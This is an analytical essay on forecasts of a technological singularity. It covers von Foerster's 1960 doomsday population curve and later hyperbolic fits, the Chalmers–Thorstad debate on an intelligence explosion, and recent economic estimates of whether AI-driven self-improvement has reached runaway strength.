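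L(t) = a0 + Σ ai / (1 + e^(−(t − mi)/wi))

Each wave of AI has a ceiling a_i, a midpoint m_i when it grows fastest, and a width w_i that sets how long it lasts. The researchers fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. The best fit had three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024 and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. They concluded that the current wave is growing at its fastest and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. A similar fit to the number of AI papers also put the midpoint in about 2024. They therefore judged that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

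The data do not fully support the conclusion. A count of systems or papers does not measure what the systems can do, and one system that could redesign itself would add only one to the total. The data also stop in 2023, before the estimated midpoint, so the estimated ceiling depends on small details in the last few points.

Kurzweil could even cite the fitted waves as support. The second ceiling is about four times the first and the third about 26 times the second, which fits the succession he describes. The forecast shows a slowdown because it leaves out a fourth wave, and Jin and colleagues themselves expect new breakthroughs before the third wave ends.

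They compared their model with several others, and the plain exponential did clearly worse. The closest rival was the log-periodic power law, a formula from the study of financial bubbles in which growth breaks down at a finite date. On the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the sum of S-curves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88, where lower is better. The S-curves had a much smaller average percentage error, but a gap of 0.33 on the criterion is too small to favour either model. The seventy years of data are therefore nearly as compatible with a curve that breaks down at a finite date as with one that levels off.

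## What does it mean when a growth curve reaches infinity on a given date?

Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity in a finite time, so he had to choose a level of computing power to get a date. Other forecasters accept such equations because a hyperbolic curve already determines a date, the moment when its formula divides by zero. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Mora and Amiot made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Doomsday* (1960). They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026).

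### From cooperation to infinity

Suppose that a population N grows each year by a share a, the birth rate minus the death rate:

dN/dt = a·N

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that crowding lowers a, because animals in a dense population compete for food and predators find them more easily. If a falls in a straight line as N rises, the result is logistic growth, which experimenters have seen in fruit flies kept in milk bottles.

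Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate. People, they argued, can form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. Each new member might make the coalition better at avoiding hazards and improving living conditions. They therefore let a rise with N:

a = a0·N^(1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants that the data have to supply. The data put k very close to 1, which means that doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. With k equal to 1, the equation for growth becomes

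dN/dt = a0·N²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a0, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. For any positive k the solution is

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where K sets the scale and t0 is the date of infinity, which the paper calls "doomsday".

According to Popular Science (2026), the world had one billion people in about 1800 and two billion in 1927. If N is the population in billions, 1/N fell from 1 to 0.5 in those 127 years. At the same rate, 1/N would reach zero after another 127 years, in 2054, and N would become infinite. Later pairs of population milestones give other dates.

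| Pair of milestones | Year when 1/N would reach zero |
|---|---|
| 1 billion (about 1800) and 2 billion (1927) | 2054 |
| 2 billion (1927) and 4 billion (1974) | 2021 |
| 4 billion (1974) and 5 billion (1987) | 2039 |
| 5 billion (1987) and 8 billion (2022) | 2080 |

If a population followed the curve exactly, every new fit would give the same year. The real population grew faster than a single hyperbola for most of the twentieth century and then more slowly, so the predicted date first moved earlier and then later.

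### Twenty-four estimates and a Friday

The 1960 paper used far more data than this. Its authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and chose the constants that made the squared gaps between curve and estimates as small as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve. The central date falls in the middle of November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Since the margin of error spans eleven years, nobody could seriously have named a day.

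On this curve, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own equation gives 0.503.)

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was modest because it extended a record of nearly two thousand years by only 4 per cent, but over that period the projected population rose from under three billion to infinity. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking margins show that the estimate stabilised as data accumulated. They don't show that the predicted date was right, because von Foerster and colleagues measured them against that same date.

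Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, misread these figures as distances into the future, which would mean Charlemagne could have calculated a doomsday in about 1100. But they are right that an observer in any period could have fitted a singularity, and that the predicted year depends heavily on when the data end.

The formula can also be applied to the past. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago and a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. It therefore treats the formula as valid only under certain conditions, and those conditions could also end in the future.

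### Why the curve looked right for decades

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

For more than 25 years after the formula was published, the world had more people than it predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science* as "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In an article for SciTechDaily (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the formula beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it in about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The actual and predicted populations were so close in those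 years that small differences between population estimates can change the date when the population fell behind.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the total did. On the curve, yearly growth is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.5 per cent in 1987 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The formula required average growth of about 2.1 per cent a year between 1974 and 1987, but the population grew by about 1.7 per cent. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. But by 1974 the population was almost half a billion ahead of the curve, and slower growth took about twenty years to erase that lead. Anyone who checked only the totals during those years would have thought the formula still worked.

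The demographer Dean Spears told the same magazine that the population had shot up because more children survived, while families were not having many more of them. Growth slowed, he explained, because death rates can fall only so far and parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. Von Foerster's curve represented this one-off change as a loop that would keep speeding up.

Critics also raised a biological objection that does not depend on demographic data. Pregnancy lasts about nine months, which limits how fast a population can double. The formula gives a world population of about 120 billion in the spring of 2025 and twice that nine months later. For that to happen, every woman and girl, whatever her age, would have had to bear twins. The curve was therefore certain to fail before its date, even with unlimited food and space.

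In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says that the population model agrees remarkably well with data from 1600 to about 1950. He thinks it may have captured a real process, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and that knowledge helped more people to survive. The economist Javier Birchenall objects to treating such a pattern as a universal law. He points out that anyone could also extend Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world until nobody was left, a forecast he considers just as unlikely. He gives the same warning about AI, where rapid progress may be real and important but will not necessarily accelerate for ever.

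### What von Foerster wanted

The paper's forecast would hold only if population growth continued on the same curve, and the paper argued for preventing that. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It treated the chosen level as less important than finding a way to maintain it. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The suggestions it mentioned included heavy taxes on larger families and one-way space travel.

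They also sided, half seriously, with the optimists in the debate about food. People had always found the technology to feed themselves, they wrote, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, *Time* magazine reported soon afterwards that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and wanted a striking way to show that unchecked growth ends in disaster.

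MacEachern searched von Foerster's archive for his intentions. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, and he kept up the performance in public, defending the mathematics against letters to *Science* that called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". An early draft had humanity "choke" to death. When the journal sent him a reply it planned to print, he wrote a withering answer, then learned the letter was a joke and hurried to revise. He also kept a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia, who told him that women without reliable birth control had no choice about family size. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern suspects from this that von Foerster hoped for reproductive freedom rather than compulsion, but admits that the exchange is not conclusive.

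Other people took the equation at face value. It appeared in textbooks on genetics and ecology into the 1980s. A chemical-industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides, and it came up in a 1971 abortion case before the United States Supreme Court.

The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly what the authors proposed. Demographers credit education, paid work, contraception and the move to cities, and Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen even without some governments' coercive policies.

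The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, the city where von Foerster was born, marked the date with its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*. Victor Yakovenko, an American physicist who has refitted the curve, organised it. The programme included discussion of the mathematics of singularities, "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time", and the population peak that demographers now expect. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), researchers there also discussed killer robots and superintelligent computers, and argued about whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it.

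### Later curves and their dates

The economist Michael Kremer gave von Foerster's loose idea of a coalition a firmer basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population produces more inventions for everyone. If technology also limits how many people the land can feed, a population's percentage growth rate should be proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer tested this on estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that it held for most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found faster technical progress in those that started with more people. Kremer was explaining the past and did not forecast a date when population would become infinite.

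In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves to population and economic output and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had already slowed by 2001, which they interpreted as the start of a change to a new regime.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes growth with a curve that never reaches infinity. It divides two million years of world output into three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with a constant doubling time and each growing roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. The curve therefore accelerates only when one mode replaces another. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days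 rather than years, but he based this on only two earlier changes of mode.

Data on the distant past are too poor to rule out either a hyperbola or a chain of exponentials, but the two imply very different futures. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* re-examined population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, became faster than exponential only gradually, and began to follow a hyperbola in about 1700. Yakovenko's talk *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* extrapolated that hyperbola to infinity in 2030. This leaves von Foerster's date almost unchanged but shortens the period over which his law holds from two thousand years to about three hundred.

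In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the American funder Open Philanthropy, addressed another weakness of earlier curves, which were smooth and treated every departure from the line as noise. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process, so that a bad century could hold back the centuries after it, and fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The simulated futures reached infinity in different years, with a median of 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he took the result as a reason to doubt that steady growth would continue.

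Another group of curves counts historical milestones, like Kurzweil's countdown chart. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian anthropologist and historian, compared Panov's list with the one that Kurzweil had taken from Modis. If r is the number of milestones per year, the fitted curves are

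r = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Kurzweil–Modis list

r = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list

In both cases, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left before the singularity. On Panov's curve, changes comparable to the invention of agriculture should have been happening about every six months at the start of 2026. These lists have the same hindsight bias as Kurzweil's chart.

Bellina and colleagues refitted several of these series with newer data or different methods.

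| Series | Earlier date | Refitted date | Error on the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Modis milestones | 2029 | 2058 | 18 years |
| Panov's transitions | 2027 | 2016 | 3 years |
| World population, 1000 to 2020 | 2026 | 2084 | 0.6 years |
| World output, 700 to 2018 | – | 2048 | 0.4 years |

The refit moved one milestone date 29 years later and put the other in the past. For population, the stated margin of error looks tiny, but the refitted date is 54 years later than Yakovenko's 2030, a difference of ninety times that margin. Such margins measure how closely the points lie to a chosen curve, not the uncertainty from choosing that curve or the years to include. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* shows the same problem with von Foerster's own formula, where a doomsday in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

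Even the refitted population curve was already too steep. Bellina and colleagues calculate that it implies about 120 million more people in the following year. That is 60 per cent more than the observed growth of about 75 million, though they say the two figures agree.

Their paper is more useful on where hyperbolas come from. It starts from the theory of the adjacent possible, which treats new things as combinations of existing ones. A set of M elements has 2^M − 1 possible combinations. Large combinations are harder to realise, so the model gives a combination of i elements the weight α^i, where α is between 0 and 1. The number of new elements per year, r, is then roughly proportional to (1 + α)^M. Each new element multiplies the rate by the same factor, which gives

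dr/dt = β·r², with β = ln(1 + α)

This is the equation von Foerster used, but here it describes the rate at which milestones arrive. For population, Bellina and colleagues allow only combinations of two, since reproduction takes a pair, and the number of people itself follows the hyperbola. Similar curves can therefore have different causes, and matching dates are weak evidence that one process produced both.

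The method gives no singularity for American patents. Each patent combines technological codes, and the number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes. But the codes accumulated at a steady pace until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. Combining old ideas need not produce hyperbolic growth if the supply of ideas to combine grows slowly. Patents measure invention imperfectly, but more directly than population does.

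### Two readings of the infinite point

Nobody in this literature expects to observe an infinite quantity. The disagreement is about what to conclude when an equation predicts one.

On one reading, a curve that reaches infinity on a given date shows that the model must fail and growth must slow before then. Von Foerster's paper makes sense when read this way, and Korotayev reads the milestone curves similarly. The argument is sound, but it gives only the latest date by which the model must fail. Population growth began to slow more than sixty years before the date on which its formula reaches infinity. Bellina and colleagues add that these equations contain no food supply or limit on fertility, so the year they reach infinity has no particular connection with the year a real limit takes effect.

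On the other reading, the date marks a coming transition to a new kind of society. Some writers in Big History, the study of cosmic and human history as one story, expect a threshold comparable to the origin of life or of agriculture. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, extrapolates a hyperbolic model of innovation to about 2040 and interprets the result as the moment when people and the internet become a "global brain". But a formula that stops giving usable values cannot describe what comes next. Heylighen gets the global brain from a separate theory about how networks evolve, which would need its own evidence even if the date were secure. In the population case, the old growth pattern did end, but the change was to smaller families.

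Bellina and colleagues question whether there is an infinite point. They prefer a model that moves forward in steps, because populations change by whole people and milestones arrive one at a time. Each step adds a finite amount, and the total is finite on every date. Their stepwise version of the milestone curve puts the next milestone in about 2045 and another in about 2065, after the smooth curve ends in 2058. They call the 2065 milestone purely speculative.

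They are right about the mathematics, but removing the infinity does not make the forecast believable. Run forward from 2020 in yearly steps, their population formula passes 500 billion people in the late 2080s and a billion billion about five years later. The model fails because it still assumes that a larger population will always grow faster.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes up that assumption in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He argues that the old acceleration depended on a loop in which more people produced better technology, and better technology supported more people, and that this loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. He suggests that AI might restore it by turning money directly into researchers.

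## Is self-improving AI bringing a singularity within reach?

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. If they speed up that work enough, each improvement will bring the next one sooner, and progress will keep accelerating even if nobody adds more researchers or computers. A rough estimate from September 2026 puts this feedback at about 60 per cent of the strength needed for that. The economists who made the estimate think the feedback is getting stronger, and by some other published figures it would already be strong enough.

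### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the argument into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. In his terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than any person. AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

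1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, because then the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If people or machines lack the capacity, the argument fails.

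The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a think tank, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, although nobody has a scale for measuring the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a person.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He acknowledged that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

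The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine it until it produces geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. But people can nearly always improve computer programs and learning algorithms.

For the third premise, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Every machine in both sequences designs a better one, as Good's argument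 requires, but only the first sequence is an explosion.

Neither sequence has a timetable. To get one, Chalmers adds a "speed explosion", in which the designers run on increasingly fast hardware. If each generation takes two years of work and runs twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years. He accepts that physical limits would stop this, but he sees little reason to think human brains are near them.

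### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and reaches infinity at eighteen. Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs equally strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

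One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

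But the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout those years because the industry spent far more on research. If better AI also provides more and better researchers, research effort can grow as the problems get harder. Declining research productivity prevents an explosion only if it outweighs that growth.

Thorstad's next reason is that a process can run only as fast as its slowest necessary part allows. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical constraints add to the problem. Chips overheat if they draw too much power, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits are real, but they don't show how far AI could improve before reaching them.

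His last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

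What this evidence shows depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten. A rating that rises linearly therefore means that the odds improve exponentially. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, had already conceded that his argument might succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. To settle the matter, the two philosophers would have to measure how much a more capable machine speeds up the next round of research, rather than choose a scale.

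Chalmers offers little evidence of that kind. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet that difference was enough for him to invent a computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad's reply succeeds, because one early breakthrough can't show that gains will remain proportionate over dozens of generations.

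Thorstad's case is strongest against forecasts of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, and weaker against forecasts of a burst of progress that lasts a few years and then runs into a limit. As a similar fallback, Chalmers suggested that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

### The threshold for runaway growth

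The disagreement about diminishing returns comes down to one exponent. Let A be the ability of AI systems, t time and k a constant that sets the initial pace:

dA/dt = k·A^n

When ability rises by 1 per cent, the speed of progress rises by about n per cent. If n is less than 1, percentage growth slows. If n is 1, growth is exponential. If n is fixed at any value above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's population equation, where n is 2.

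In the table below, ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 20 per cent a year.

| Year | n = 0.5 | n = 1 | n = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.24 | 4.95 | 25 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 50 | 36 | about 22,000 | no meaningful value |

If n is 0.5, ability after t years is (1 + 0.1t)². It quadruples in ten years, but by then its growth rate has halved to 10 per cent a year. If n is 1.5, ability is 1/(1 − 0.1t)². It quadruples in five years, and by then its growth rate has doubled to 40 per cent a year. AI improves AI in both cases, but only the second formula reaches infinity in a finite time, at ten years.

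Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used this equation to calculate a date for the singularity. He measured ability by processor speed, which he assumed would double every eighteen months, and he assumed that a human brain was a hundred times as fast as the best computers. On these assumptions, the machines would catch up in ten years. They would then take over their own design, which makes n equal to 2, and their ability would become infinite about two years later, or around 2032 counting from 2020.

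Kendiukhov presented the numbers only as an illustration, and noted that a tenfold error about the brain would move the date by less than five years. An error about n could move it much more. If growth at the moment of catching up is the same but n is 1.1 instead of 2, the formula reaches infinity about 22 years later instead of two, and if n is 0.9, it never reaches infinity.

Growth can also keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity. In another of Kendiukhov's cases, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of ability, which produces the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. Here n is always above 1 but keeps falling towards it. Finding that AI progress is accelerating would therefore not be enough to date a singularity.

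### What raises and lowers n

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, broke this exponent into parts that researchers can try to measure. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method trains an equally capable system with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. In simplified notation, the exponent is

n = s + r·c

Here s measures how existing algorithms affect the search for better ones, apart from any help from AI. The other two numbers, c and r, describe the feedback through AI. A 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems c per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up research by r per cent.

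Suppose s is 0.3, r is 0.6 and c is 2. Then n is 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, and progress runs away as in the last column of the table. Now suppose AI writes code quickly but researchers must wait weeks for computers to test it, so r falls to 0.1. Then n is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and progress slows.

When ideas become harder to find, s falls. With r back at 0.6, reducing s from 0.3 to −0.3 lowers n to 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that s is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that estimates for software and AI algorithms are also too low to produce an acceleration without other feedback. Thorstad is right to expect the same of AI. But even if s is low or negative, n can exceed 1 if the feedback through AI is strong enough.

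Scarce computing power mainly lowers r. AI companies test new ideas by training models, and by one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. More capable AI researchers can propose more experiments, but they need chips both to run those experiments and to do their own thinking. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

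People can also be a bottleneck if AI does most of the research but lacks the judgement to choose good projects. A shortage of high-quality data or of computing power for training would make the resulting systems less capable.

An AI that speeds up only some parts of the work may produce what the economists call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress on the first process may look explosive until the second uses nearly all the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

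### The evidence of 2026

To compare their condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

The first number is the return to research. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1. The second is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5 on their scale. The third is how strongly research responds to capability. Multiplying the first two gives 6.5, so the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

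The economists used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate an actual gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use. The product is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. They concluded that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself now, but that the feedback seems to be strengthening and could cross the threshold soon.

The choice of scale doesn't affect this result, because stretching the capability scale would make one number larger and the other smaller in the same proportion. This removes the problem that troubled both Chalmers and Thorstad, but the estimate still depends on poorly known inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how much the required gain changes if the other inputs stay the same.

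| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 42 per cent |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold (the value they used) | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 7 per cent |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, AI would have to help research twice as much as it does now.

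The 9 per cent is uncertain too. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4. A report by Favaro and Clark found that the lines of code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. All these figures are increases, but people can misjudge their own productivity, and merging more code doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more discoveries. The productivity of people who use AI is also different from the quantity used in the model, which is the extra research gained from one more point of capability.

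Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to find the missing number, using company budgets. If a company divides its money to get the most research per dollar, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. This share has to be multiplied by a factor that compares the effect of having better AI researchers with the effect of having more of them, which older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI, and at the lower factor even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

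By the same method, a gain of 9 per cent implies that companies spend 30 to 60 per cent of their research budgets on running AI. The economists think the real share is still low, so the two methods give different results. But the factor comes from dated studies that used different tasks and models, and the share may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

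AI working alone has had mixed results in tests. In recent system cards, models generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Reviewers in one study rated AI research ideas highly compared with human ones, but another study found weaknesses in how AI chose and carried out research.

Rapid progress in AI is weak evidence of runaway self-improvement because the inputs to AI development are growing so fast. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at leading companies have doubled or tripled each year. Progress could continue at today's pace, or speed up, because companies keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without growth in these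 outside inputs, and nobody has observed AI development under those conditions.

### From faster research to a faster economy

Runaway progress in AI research might leave most of the economy unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. AI could become superhuman at optimising code and benchmark scores without getting much better at work where success is harder to check. Chalmers raised the same possibility, separating the ability that improves itself, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems. He thought the two would probably rise together, if only because better programmers could build systems with the other abilities, but he called this an open question.

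Economic growth can also strengthen the feedback. More capable AI brings in more money, which buys the chips and data needed to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their condition, but the total still has to exceed 1. They estimate the feedback within research at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but most of their spending still comes from investors, and building data centres takes longer than copying software. The economists expect these loops to be slower than the feedback within research.

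In 2015 the American economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching economic singularity, by which he meant a large acceleration of growth, not necessarily to infinity. If information technology were about to drive explosive growth, it should be replacing other inputs quickly enough to show up in ordinary statistics, for example as a rising share of national income going to capital instead of labour. According to Kendiukhov, the tests tended to show that a singularity was not near.

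Those results predate today's AI, but newer evidence also shows little effect on the economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is too little to bring about an economic singularity. Still, a survey of ordinary firms would not detect an acceleration confined to AI laboratories, and executives may underestimate AI's future effects.

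### What the forecasts date

Many forecasts that people quote as dates for the singularity are about something else, such as human-level AI. Thorstad cites two surveys of AI researchers on that question. In a survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2016, and their median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance within 40 years and a 90 per cent chance within 100. The answers changed somewhat with the wording of the question. Both surveys are much older than the systems described above, so they are poor guides to what researchers expect now.

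Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI before 2040 would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. His argument allows decades for the step from human-level AI to AI+ (AI more intelligent than any human), and decades more for the step to AI++ (superintelligence). On his schedule, superintelligence would therefore arrive well after human-level AI.

Two widely read forecasts place it much sooner. Whitfill and Wu note that the essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projects superintelligence by the end of this decade. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, projects it for 2027. Both forecasts rely on recursive self-improvement, so they depend on strong feedback as well as continued progress. If n stays below 1, AI could match people at every task and then improve more and more slowly.

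An intelligence explosion could also begin before AGI. Chalmers points out that self-improvement can start below the human level if the system is good enough at designing its successors. An AI that excelled at algorithm research but could not run a shop would not count as AGI, yet it might push n above 1. The date of AGI therefore does not set an earliest or latest date for an intelligence explosion.

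### Has self-improvement already begun?

People who say that recursive self-improvement is already happening often mean different things by it. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, a member of his group, compared the definitions in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They list Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who use the term for any feedback in which AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help.

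Under Musk's definition, the process has certainly begun, but that is weak evidence for a singularity. AI has long helped to improve AI, and such feedback can occur whether n is above or below 1.

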